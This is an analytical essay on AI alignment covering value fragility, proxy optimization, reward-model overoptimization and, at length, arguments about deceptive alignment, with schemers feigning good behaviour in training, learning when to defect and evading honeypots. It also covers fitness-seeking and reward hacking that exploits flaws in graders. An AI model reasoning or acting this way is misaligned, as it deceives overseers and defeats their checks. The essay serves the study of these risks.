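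Pretrained models are biased because their training text comes from some cultures more than others. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, 2026) examined how a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little post-training, summarised laws, speeches and works of philosophy from several cultures. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into an argument for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between men and women. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because committees had already worded those documents to suit many countries.

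These examples come from an old model and don't give an error rate. GPT-3 may have understood what Merkel meant and only been writing in the most likely voice on the internet of 2021, an American one. But the distortions ran in a predictable direction, and a designer who used a short pointer without checking would get the American version.

Another test comes a little closer to idealized values because it involved predicting how opinion would change. The General Social Survey has recorded Americans' attitudes to matters like abortion and same-sex relationships since 1972. When researchers held back the later surveys and asked language models to forecast them, the models beat standard statistical extrapolation by a factor of 2.2. Memorization may explain some of that advantage, since the later surveys could have been in the training text. In a cleaner test, GPT-4o had to predict the 2024 results,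 which came after its training data ended. It predicted that opinion would keep becoming more liberal, but opinion moved the other way, especially among Republicans and young adults. A shift in opinion isn't the same as improvement through reflection, so these results don't show what people would think after ideal reflection. They do suggest that the model had learned a trend but not what could reverse it.

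### Fragility

How much error a designer can tolerate depends on whether human values are fragile. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares them to a phone number, because dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Complexity is the number of bits in a description, while fragility is how quickly the result gets worse as some of those bits change. A ten-digit number is simple, at about 33 bits, but very fragile. A photograph of your friend may contain millions of bits, yet you would still recognize her with thousands of pixels wrong. Even if a pretrained model supplies most of the bits needed to describe human values, fragility remains a problem unless those bits are accurate enough.

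*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that human values are fragile by describing futures that each lack one of them. In the best-known example, a mind has almost all of human morality but no dislike of repetition, so it finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either. A third mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky didn't know whether this last case was possible. He claimed that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

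Yudkowsky argues that a system which explores only as a means will stop when further search is no longer useful, and then repeat the best thing it has found. This answers the objection that an intelligent system might want novelty anyway, because exploring is useful. Critics of his essay have pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard use similar search patterns, for good mathematical reasons. The human dislike of repetition is also oddly specific. *In Praise of Boredom* observes that nobody gets bored with obeying the same laws of physics every day. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be tedious, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. An AI that understood novelty as "no two moments exactly alike" could satisfy itself by changing the colours.

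If small differences in values ruin a strongly optimized future, the differences between people's values would seem to ruin it too. A reader who commented on the essay in *What is human morals and metamorals?* drew this conclusion, saying that a future that preserved human morality on average might still horrify him, though less than a galaxy of paperclips would. This could be a further reason to worry, or a sign that the argument proves too much, since most people don't think a stranger's considered values would produce a worthless universe.

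### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of the argument about omissions. In its model, L attributes describe the world, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. The person gives an AI a proxy goal that includes only J of the L attributes. The theorem's only assumption about the AI's behavior is that it raises the proxy as high as possible.

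Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the resource limit is that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can go below zero.

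| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the designers benefit at first because revenue and engagement had been neglected. The best possible result is 20, but the AI continues past that point and leaves the designers worse off than when they started. Every proxy with two of the four attributes eventually produces a loss.

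The loss in this example is modest because nothing can fall below zero. The theorem covers much worse cases, under two conditions. First, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. Then, for any level u, optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility below u.

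A world with two attributes, a and b, shows how this happens. Let the person's utility be a + b, the resource limit be e^a + e^b ≤ 2, and the AI's proxy be a alone. The best state is a = 0 and b = 0, with utility 0. But lowering b always frees a little more room for a, so the AI keeps lowering it, even though a can never reach ln 2 (about 0.693). Going from b = −9 to b = −10 raises a by only about 0.00004, so utility falls by almost 1. At b = −100, utility is about −99.3.

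### Concepts that are slightly wrong

Katja Grace objected to the fragility thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She noted that the standard examples, like those in Yudkowsky's essay, all involve a written description that omits something entirely, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns what faces look like from photographs doesn't make that kind of mistake. Its representation of a face may be slightly off, but what it produces is still very facelike, and a learned representation of human values might be similarly close.

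The recommendation example gives her some support. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives too little weight to diversity and well-being. Under the same resource limit, the AI sets each attribute in proportion to its weight. Utility ends at 19.9 out of a possible 20 if diversity and well-being get 80% of their proper weight, and at 19.0 if they get half. It approaches the 14.14 that comes from leaving them out only when their weight is close to zero.

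A proxy for human values can be almost right in ordinary cases and still produce a terrible outcome when an AI maximizes it. Suppose utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of four attributes, one of which is revenue, so that each matters more as it becomes scarce. If there are 20 units to share out, the best division is 5 units each. A proxy that adds up the attributes, with 1% extra weight on revenue, values small changes near this division almost correctly, and a test on ordinary cases might not reveal the error. But an AI that maximizes the proxy will put all 20 units into revenue and leave the other attributes at zero, which makes utility minus infinity. The proxy's weights are almost right, but it leaves out the effect of scarcity.

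John Wentworth made a similar point in reply to Grace. He argued that whether a goal close to the right one gives a good result depends on what "close" means. Two goals that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or vice versa, and he worried that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant. Another participant answered that machine learning is good at finding such measures, noting that hand-written rules for recognizing speech and images were very fragile, while learned systems now do both well. Wentworth agreed that a model trained on rich enough data would probably have a human-like concept of a tree, but he didn't expect the same for values and wanted some way to verify the match.

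By the end, Wentworth and the other participant were partly answering different questions. The other participant was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought that safety work consists of checking. He compared himself to an engineer who has to build the largest bridge in the world and won't rely on the record of smaller bridges. That standard seems right for a system nobody could switch off, but it is a less persuasive reason to ignore the record of existing models, which is still evidence about what learned concepts are like.

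### Typical examples and extreme ones

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists several objections to the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, and its comparison with faces became one of the most disputed. Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A face generator produces typical examples of what it has learned. An AI that optimizes the world for a concept searches for the highest-scoring example, which can be very different. Similarly, a language model can write a decent essay, but the text to which it assigns the highest probability might be a single word, or one word repeated over and over.

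Image models provide some evidence for Soares's side. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, the simplest methods produce noise and high-frequency patterns that look meaningless to people. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, also support his side. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that a network trained to recognize birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that contains many things that obviously aren't birds. Such inputs are rare, and an ordinary user may never encounter one, but an optimizer might encounter them all the time because it searches for high scores.

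Defenders of Grace's comparison answered that nobody uses a face generator in the way Soares described, and that she claimed only that learned models of faces don't leave out important features. I think both claims are correct. Whether they apply to an AI depends on whether it acts more like the generator or like a search for high scores. A system that imitates good human plans is like the generator, because it stays close to typical examples. Critics replied that imitation won't take a system much beyond human ability, and that developers who want more will turn to reinforcement learning, which searches for high scores.

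Developers already do this when they train chatbots against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A reward model is the closest thing in ordinary use to Barnett's callable function. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how reliable reward models remain under such training. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

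The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. When the optimization consisted of sampling n answers and keeping the best, the curve fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain according to the large model, α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the starting model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance it has gone. Larger reward models did better, as did those trained on more comparisons. So accuracy buys room to optimize, though not an unlimited amount. The experiment has one obvious limitation, since the "true" values belonged to another network and not to people.

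Why this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. An answer's score is its real quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, picking the highest score always helps, and half of the winning answer's advantage in score is real. But suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the judge and gets a bonus, and these bonuses vary enormously in size. The best of ten answers will contain such an exploit only 1% of the time, but the best of ten thousand almost certainly will. The answer with the largest bonus then wins, and its real quality is about average.

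Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. When errors have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large ones are not vanishingly rare, a policy can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the model it started from. This can happen even with the usual precaution of keeping the policy close to that model. They also examined existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which are safer. This slightly supports Barnett's view, but it applies only to how reward models of that time judged text. A model judging plans that affect the whole world could easily have worse errors.

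### Systems that act within limits

All these failures require a lot of optimization, and much of the case against fragility is that real systems may not optimize that hard. A quantilizer, for example, is a proposed design that takes plans from a trusted source, such as the plans people would normally make, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always choosing the best-scoring plan. This makes any particular plan at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the system picked at random from all the source's plans. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that the judge scores highly, and q is 1%, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds however wrong the judge is, but the system can't find plans much better than the trusted source would produce.

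People can also correct the goal as they go. Employers and suppliers have long worked with contracts that don't mention everything they care about. Some contracts leave gaps on purpose because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI designers should likewise assume the goal will always be incomplete.

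Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when correction works. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses up. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start that is 0.5 for revenue and engagement, and about 0.07 for the other two, so it makes sense to tell the AI to pursue revenue and engagement. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the AI. They then get the full utility of 20, instead of the 14.14 they would get if the AI kept optimizing the same incomplete proxy.

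Reviewing an AI's goal periodically works only under fairly strict conditions. The AI must not waste resources, because an AI that might sacrifice any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue is safe only if people switch it off immediately. It must change the world slowly compared with how often people review its goal, and it must not interfere with the review. People must also be able to tell which neglected attribute now matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another safeguard, in which the AI leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. This removes the danger, but in the example the AI can no longer provide any benefit. Diversity and well-being, each fixed at 7, use up 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't rise at all.

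Grace had put the same condition in words, writing that if an AI doesn't abruptly take over the world, what matters is how fast people can correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. Earlier still, a reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay had agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. If so, how accurate an AI's values need to be depends on facts about power and speed that are unrelated to what the model has learned.

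Steven Byrnes added that people could keep control through the AI itself. If an AI understood the human wish for autonomy well enough, it would ask permission before doing anything drastic or irreversible, even if it were very powerful. Its other concepts could then be rough, because people would catch the mistakes. It would mainly need an accurate concept of which actions require permission, which is surely easier to specify than the whole of human values. But the AI would have to want that permission and keep asking for it even after it became able to act without it. An AI that asked only while people could correct it would behave the same way in training.

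## Whether deceptive goals become just as cheap

Hubinger objected to Barnett that making human values simpler to specify doesn't help by itself, because a better world model (the part of an AI's knowledge that represents how things work) makes every other goal simpler to specify too. On his account, training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the training data. The result therefore depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals, and a better model may simplify them all.

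The rival he worries about most is a deceptive goal, where a model behaves well in training in order to pursue something else later. His 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want control of the company for their own purposes. A candidate in the last group who is clever enough will do excellent work while the child is watching.

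### Only the difference counts

Suppose that the simplicity prior describes how training chooses among goals, so that a goal A starts with a weight of 2^−K(A | M). The training data D then change this weight. Multiply it by P(D | A), the probability that a system with goal A would behave as the training data require. Do the same for a rival goal B, and divide one result by the other:

odds of A against B = 2^(K(B | M) − K(A | M)) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

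If the model M reduces the complexity of both goals by the same amount, the reduction cancels out in the exponent. The table shows this with invented figures for two goals that fit the training data equally well.

| | Human values | Deceptive rival | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 60 bits | 50 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the rival |
| Better model that saves 30 bits on each | 30 bits | 20 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the rival |
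| Better model that saves 25 bits on values and 5 on the rival | 35 bits | 45 bits | 1,024 to 1 for human values |

A thousand rivals that each take the same number of bits to specify have the same combined weight as one rival that takes about 10 fewer bits, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97. In the last row of the table, a thousand rivals at 45 bits each would almost exactly cancel the advantage of human values. In the first row, a thousand rivals at 50 bits each would raise the odds against human values to about a million to one.

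People write a great deal about kindness and fairness and very little about filling the universe with gold coins, so further pretraining could easily reduce the complexity of human values more than that of a rival goal like the gold coins. Hubinger claimed only that the relative difficulty doesn't *necessarily* change.

His point also needs a qualification. No goal can have a description shorter than zero bits, so a single rival's description can be at most K(V | M) bits shorter than that of human values. The same limit applies to all the rivals together, because the weights of all goals add up to at most 1. If human values fit the data as well as the rivals do, the odds against them are therefore at most 2^K(V | M) to 1. At 60 bits this limit is about 10^18 to 1, which is too weak to be reassuring, but at 10 bits it is only 1,024 to 1.

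Hubinger's talk describes alignment as being some number of bits "underwater", meaning that an aligned goal takes that many more bits to specify than a deceptive one. If the number is 10, he thinks a modest technique such as combining several models might be enough, but if it is 10,000, developers may have to rebuild the training process from scratch. Reducing the number of bits that human values take does help, because if they take only a few hundred given the model, alignment can't be 10,000 bits underwater.

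### Why training behaviour can't separate them

The second factor in the formula, the ratio of fits, normally lets a learner overcome a bad prior. If one goal predicts the training data even slightly better than another, its advantage grows with every example. Suppose a rival goal makes the right behaviour only 99% as likely as the intended goal does on each example. After about 690 examples, the intended goal's better fit offsets a 10-bit lead for the rival in the prior.

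The intended goal never gains this advantage over the goal of a perfectly deceptive system. Suppose a system trained on a video game about collecting gold coins comes to care about having as many gold coins as possible over all of time. If it knows that it is in training, and that training would change its goal if it misbehaved, it can work out that doing exactly what its trainers want for now will get it the most coins eventually. It then behaves in training just as a system with the intended goal would, so the ratio of fits is 1 on every example and more examples don't change it.

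The same reasoning applies to a goal of making stamps or paperclips. Almost any goal that reaches far enough into the future gives a system a reason to behave well in training, so the system can have whichever of these goals is simplest to specify. Once it behaves well for this reason, the content of its goal no longer affects its score, and training has little tendency to change the goal.

Developers can try to catch such a system with a honeypot, a test in which it seems to have a safe opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects honeypots to catch some early deceptive systems. He is less hopeful that further training would correct their goals, because training can also remove the misbehavior by making a system more cautious about when to defect, which is a smaller change.

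Hubinger uses another analogy, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris, to compare how complex different goals are. God wants people to follow the Bible, and three kinds of person do so perfectly. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says, so he studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible and follows it to avoid hell. A system like Jesus has to contain a full description of what its designers want, while a system like Luther needs a pointer to it. A system like Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal, which doesn't get more complex when the designers' wishes do.

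The deceptive model should be compared with the Luther model, whose goal is the kind that might take few bits to specify under the newer argument. Hubinger thinks that specifying Luther's pointer would still take a fair amount of information because it has to be exactly right. "What this person says", "what the person in that chair says" and "what Bob, the head of the company, says" agree nearly all the time, but a system with the wrong one will eventually score worse. Choosing one of a thousand such candidates takes only about 10 bits, however, so the simplicity argument for deception concerns a fairly small number of bits, at least for a model that already has all these concepts.

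### How small the saving may be

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) found that people who use the simplicity argument are often vague about what they mean by "simple". Hubinger means the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith isn't sure the difference between languages is small enough to ignore here. He prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because a network has a limited number of them.

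He warns against a third meaning, in which "simple" means only "probable". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, it takes less evidence to establish that the murderer is a man than that he is a man with brown hair and a dog. That difference doesn't depend on how complicated any suspect is. Similarly, training might be likely to produce a schemer because there are so many possible schemers, even if no particular schemer is simple.

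To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each one then takes up at most a million parameters. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty in order to seem honest, so it can save parameters only on the pointer that picks out which concept is its goal.

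A pointer to a simple concept may be no shorter than a pointer to a complex one. Pleasure may be a simpler idea than wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but in a model that has both concepts, an instruction to "go for that" is equally short for either. The lengths would differ if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered list. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634, which takes 14 bits in plain binary, and the first hundred entries include a long-term goal that would motivate scheming, which takes at most 7. The pointer to the scheming goal is then at least 7 bits shorter, an advantage of at least 128 to 1, because the designers need one particular entry while a schemer can use the first suitable one. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the argument, though he doubts that networks contain anything much like a list.

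He also gives a rough upper limit on the difference in parameters between goals. A model with 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, can give each a 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, a goal with an average address needs at most 50 more parameters than the rival that needs the fewest. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other useful work, and 50 spare parameters in a trillion would do almost nothing. But under a simplicity prior, which halves a goal's probability with each extra bit, a 50-bit saving favours the simpler goal by about 10^15 to 1. His estimate is therefore reassuring only if real training penalizes each extra bit much less than the prior does, and nobody has measured the real penalty.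 If each bit reduced a goal's chances by 7% instead of 50%, 10 extra bits would roughly halve them, and 50 would put the goal behind by about 38 to 1.

There are also reasons to doubt that training penalizes complex goals severely. If training selected very strongly for simplicity, and the route it took didn't matter, a model should end up with the simplest long-term goal, whatever its training had been about. In Carlsmith's example, if maximizing hydrogen happened to be the simplest goal, a system trained only on gold coins should end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had never come up. He is sceptical of this, and most accounts of deceptive AI instead give it a goal related to its training. That could be because concepts that come up often in training become simpler to specify, but the intended goal would benefit in the same way, since what the trainers want comes up constantly.

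### The extra reasoning that deception takes

A deceptive system has to do more reasoning than an honest one. A system whose goal is to help can start looking for the most helpful answer right away. A deceptive system whose goal is, say, to get gold also has to work out that helping now will get it more gold later, and consider whether to stop pretending yet.

Hubinger accepts that this takes more computation but denies that it makes the system more complex. The schemer can work out its strategy afresh each time it acts, so its weights don't have to contain the strategy. Selecting for fast algorithms, but not for short ones, would then favour honest systems. He sees only a little hope in this because he thinks developers who want capable models will avoid selecting for speed. His evidence is an experiment on language models of various sizes trained to translate. The smallest models that could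 fit the training data did worst on new text. This is only indirect evidence about speed, since the experiment varied the number of parameters, which limits both how complex an algorithm a network can hold and how much computation it can do.

Carlsmith replied that the extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. Deciding when to defect is a skill, and a network that never needs it could use those parameters for something else. This objection would be minor if the schemer's goal saved a million parameters, but if it saves a few dozen, even a very small routine for managing the deception could cancel the saving.

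Another critic asked why an honest system couldn't have an equally simple goal. The goal could be "do what the training process is trying to get me to do", and the system could work out at run time what that involves, as the schemer does. Hubinger's answer relied on an extreme case, in which the system's world model is very simple, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and the system derives everything else as it goes along. Such a system would have no existing concept of its trainers' wishes for its goal to refer to, so an honest goal would have to spell them out. This could be right for an idealized reasoner, but it describes a pretrained language model poorly, since such a model already has concepts of trainers, wishes and helpfulness.

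### Arguments from counting

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than on bits. It holds that many goals would lead a system to scheme but only a narrow range would lead it to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 examples right. Nearly all of these functions give nonsense for the remaining pairs, but real networks learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

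A network can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit a training set while doing no better than chance on new cases. Many of these networks had weights close to those of a good network, yet ordinary training still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new cases.

Hubinger and others answered that the parody counts functions when it should count the ways of filling a network's memory, because training adjusts the contents of that memory. For example, a network stored in a one-megabyte file has 8 million bits. If a table of memorized answers takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can take any values, so 2^4,000,000 different files contain the table. A general rule for addition might take up only a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. In that case 2^7,992,000 files contain the rule, which is 2^3,992,000 times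 as many. Counting files this way amounts to applying the simplicity prior.

The counting argument and the simplicity argument are then the same. One reply to Belrose and Pope describes a hypothetical program that contains only the words "the goal is" and takes its goal from whatever comes next in memory. This program is shorter than one that ends in "helpfulness", and there are far more ways to complete it, since the next word could be "aardvark", "abacus" or many others.

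This answers the parody, but it also weakens the counting argument. Rivals count only in proportion to their weight. A million rivals that each take 20 more bits to specify than human values have about the same total weight as one rival that takes as many bits as human values. So we can learn little from the number of possible schemers until somebody estimates how many bits it takes to specify their goals given the model, and whether the rest of the schemer takes extra bits.

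*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) raises a different objection, based on Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a circle contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the edge, and you draw a random chord across the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The probability is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the "random chord", and "a random goal" has the same problem.

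In the discussion that followed, a defender of the counting argument replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling goals, unless someone builds a lot of very specific information into the procedure. The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs.

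The defender's claim is probably true, but pretraining puts a lot of very specific information into the procedure. The defender allowed for this and offered some figures, admittedly the first that came to mind. A random superintelligent network would have about one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly. Starting from a pretrained model would raise that to an average of perhaps 20%, and post-training to perhaps 50%. On these figures, counting explains only the first chance, while the other two depend on what the model learned and how developers trained it.

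Belrose and Pope also object that talk of a network's "goal" is misleading. They think a trained network has many habits, each suited to some context, and that a goal is an observer's summary of what those habits produce. They imagine a hospital system that generates a large number of plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Even with an enormous number of plans to choose from, they argue, the system would pick one that happened to fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without operating, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

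If they are right, K(B | M) can't be the number of bits needed to fill in a slot marked "goal". But the formula can still be used to compare a whole honest system with a whole deceptive one, and that comparison would include everything scheming requires. Belrose and Pope think this counts heavily against schemers. They argue that deep networks tend to behave like collections of shallower ones, and that a shallow network would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming involves. This argument is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because most of their essay only removes reasons to expect schemers, which leaves the question open.

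### What a model learns first

The discussion so far treats training as a choice among finished systems, but the early steps of a real training run may affect where it ends up. This is called path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, the copies sometimes handled new kinds of cases very differently, which suggests that the path matters. However, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that training arrives at particular functions about as often as picking weights at random and keeping those that fit the data would. Hubinger thought it slightly more likely that the path matters little, but he considered both possible and expected deception either way.

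If the path does matter, the formula no longer gives the odds, and the order in which a system learns things becomes important. Hubinger supposes that a system starts with rough stand-ins for its intended goal, such as "go right" when it is meant to reach a coin that is always on the right. As it learns about the world, it eventually acquires situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is an AI in training and how the training works. By then it understands what the trainers want more accurately than its rough goals reflect, and its score will improve if training leads it to use that knowledge.

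One way to do this is to replace the rough goals with a pointer to what the trainers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if the duckling first sees a farmer. Training then has to correct the pointer, and each correction improves the score only a little. The other way is to keep the rough goals but extend them into the far future. The system will then work out that it should please its trainers for now, and its score rises at once to the best its knowledge allows. Hubinger thinks the second way is easier for training to find.

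Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that language models learn in a safer order. Pretraining gives a model a good understanding of instructions and ordinary ethics before it has any real goals. When post-training begins to give it goals, the easiest way is to use the concepts it already has, so it never needs a rough stand-in for them. A model pursuing a mistaken idea of what its trainers want also can't deceive them about the mistake, because it hasn't detected it. If the mistake leads to a bad answer, training corrects the idea itself. By contrast, a model whose goal was already to make paperclips could keep that goal while learning what the trainers want and using that knowledge to please them.

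Wheaton also doubts that training could reach a deceptive goal by small steps, because each step has to improve the score immediately. Making a goal slightly longer-term doesn't improve the score if the system doesn't know it is in training, and knowing this gives a system without a long-term goal no reason to deceive anyone. Even if the system does know, a goal that reaches only slightly further ahead gives it too little reason to scheme and competes with the task at hand. Hubinger describes a large reward for the finished change, but Wheaton argues that the first small part of that change may not improve the score at all.

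This is perhaps the strongest reply to the argument for deception, because it only requires human values to be available before rival goals, not simpler to specify than all of them. But it rests partly on the claim that pretraining won't produce situational awareness, since most text on the internet contains no information about a model's own situation. That claim looks weaker now. As Hubinger noted, a model that can predict machine learning papers must represent how training works, and people have since written a great deal about chatbots and how companies train them. A newer model may begin post-training with a good representation of what its trainers want and of what training is.

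Long-term goals are then the last barrier. Wheaton expects developers to train for them deliberately, but only after training models on shorter tasks, by which time the intended goal should be firmly in place. This is reasonable, but it depends on the early training having aimed the model at the right concept rather than one that gives the same answers on short tasks.

Hubinger thinks pretraining alone is unlikely to produce a schemer. Predicting text seems to be a very simple goal to specify, much simpler than human values, though in 2023 he thought it might or might not be simpler than a deceptive goal. Carlsmith couldn't see why predicting the next word should be much simpler than getting a high reward in the current task. If it isn't, whatever protects a pretrained model against scheming should also offer some protection during reinforcement learning, though the model may end up pursuing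 the reward instead of what its trainers intended.

### Which motives survive selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, brought these possibilities into one framework in December 2025. In their "behavioural selection model", a network's patterns of thought, including its motives, gain influence when they cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen them. At least three kinds of motivation do well under this model. A fitness-seeker's goal is whatever leads to its own selection, such as a high reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal and pursues selection as a means to it. A third kind of system has a patchwork of motives, none of which would earn the highest reward alone, but which together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

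All three kinds can fit the training data about equally well, so the result depends on the prior in the formula, which the framework doesn't specify. The framework allows for several sources of bias, including a preference for simple goals, and Mallen and Shlegeris think their combined effect is hard to predict.

Adding fitness-seekers changes the comparison between human values and deceptive goals, since a simple goal like "get a high reward" takes probability away from both. Suppose human values take 60 bits to specify, a schemer's goal takes 50, and a fitness-seeker's takes 45. The fitness-seeker is then 32 times as likely as the schemer. Adding it doesn't make human values more likely, but the most probable failure is now a fitness-seeker rather than a schemer. That could matter a great deal to the people who live with the system. A fitness-seeker would probably behave in use much as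 it did in training, and its goals may be limited in time and scale, while a schemer is waiting for a chance to stop behaving that way.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the same general point, that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important influence, an AI's reflection on its own motives. The formula leaves this out too. It gives the odds of various goals at the end of training, but a system with conflicting motives may later try to decide which of them it endorses, and its training may never have rewarded it for deciding well.

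## Whether proxy goals become just as cheap

A model that predicts human writing needs a concept of what is good, but it also needs several concepts that are easy to mistake for it. To predict letters to a newspaper, it has to represent what people approve of, which is sometimes cruel. To predict advertisements and campaign speeches, it has to represent what sounds good. A model trained on text about how companies train chatbots can also represent what the rater (the person or program that grades a model's answers) will reward. Each of these concepts could serve as a proxy goal, which agrees with the intended goal on the training cases but differs elsewhere.

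Pretraining shortens the pointers to all four goals. In a catalogue of a million concepts, picking out any of them would take about 20 bits. In English, "do what is good" is four characters shorter than "do what sounds good", but nobody knows which pointer is shorter inside a network. Soares had this in mind when he warned that a model learns what people think they value along with what they value.

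No training example counts against a perfectly deceptive system, but a system with a proxy goal makes mistakes that people can catch. For example, a system whose goal is to sound good will choose a fluent false answer over a clumsy true one, and a grader who knows the facts can give the false answer a lower score. Such examples shift the ratio of fits in the odds formula towards the intended goal.

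### The price in examples

Suppose that training consists of choosing the better of two answers, and that "what sounds good" starts with a 10-bit lead over "what is good", or odds of 1,024 to 1. In most pairs the better answer also sounds better, so both goals predict the same choice and the odds don't move. Suppose that in the remaining pairs the graders choose the truly better answer 90% of the time. The intended goal predicts their choice with probability 0.9 when they get it right and 0.1 when they slip, and the proxy does the reverse. On average, one such pair moves the odds towards the intended goal by

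0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

Four pairs on which the two goals disagree roughly cancel the proxy's lead, and eight put the intended goal ahead by about a thousand to one. If the goals disagree on one pair in a thousand, a designer who collects pairs at random needs about 8,000 to get those eight, though one who knows what to look for can write them by hand. Real training follows the formula only loosely and might need many more pairs, but still a finite number.

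The designer has to provide example pairs to rule out each proxy, though one pair may count against several. Eight pairs about fluent falsehoods do nothing to rule out "what an educated American would approve of". Designers also won't write pairs to rule out a proxy they haven't thought of.

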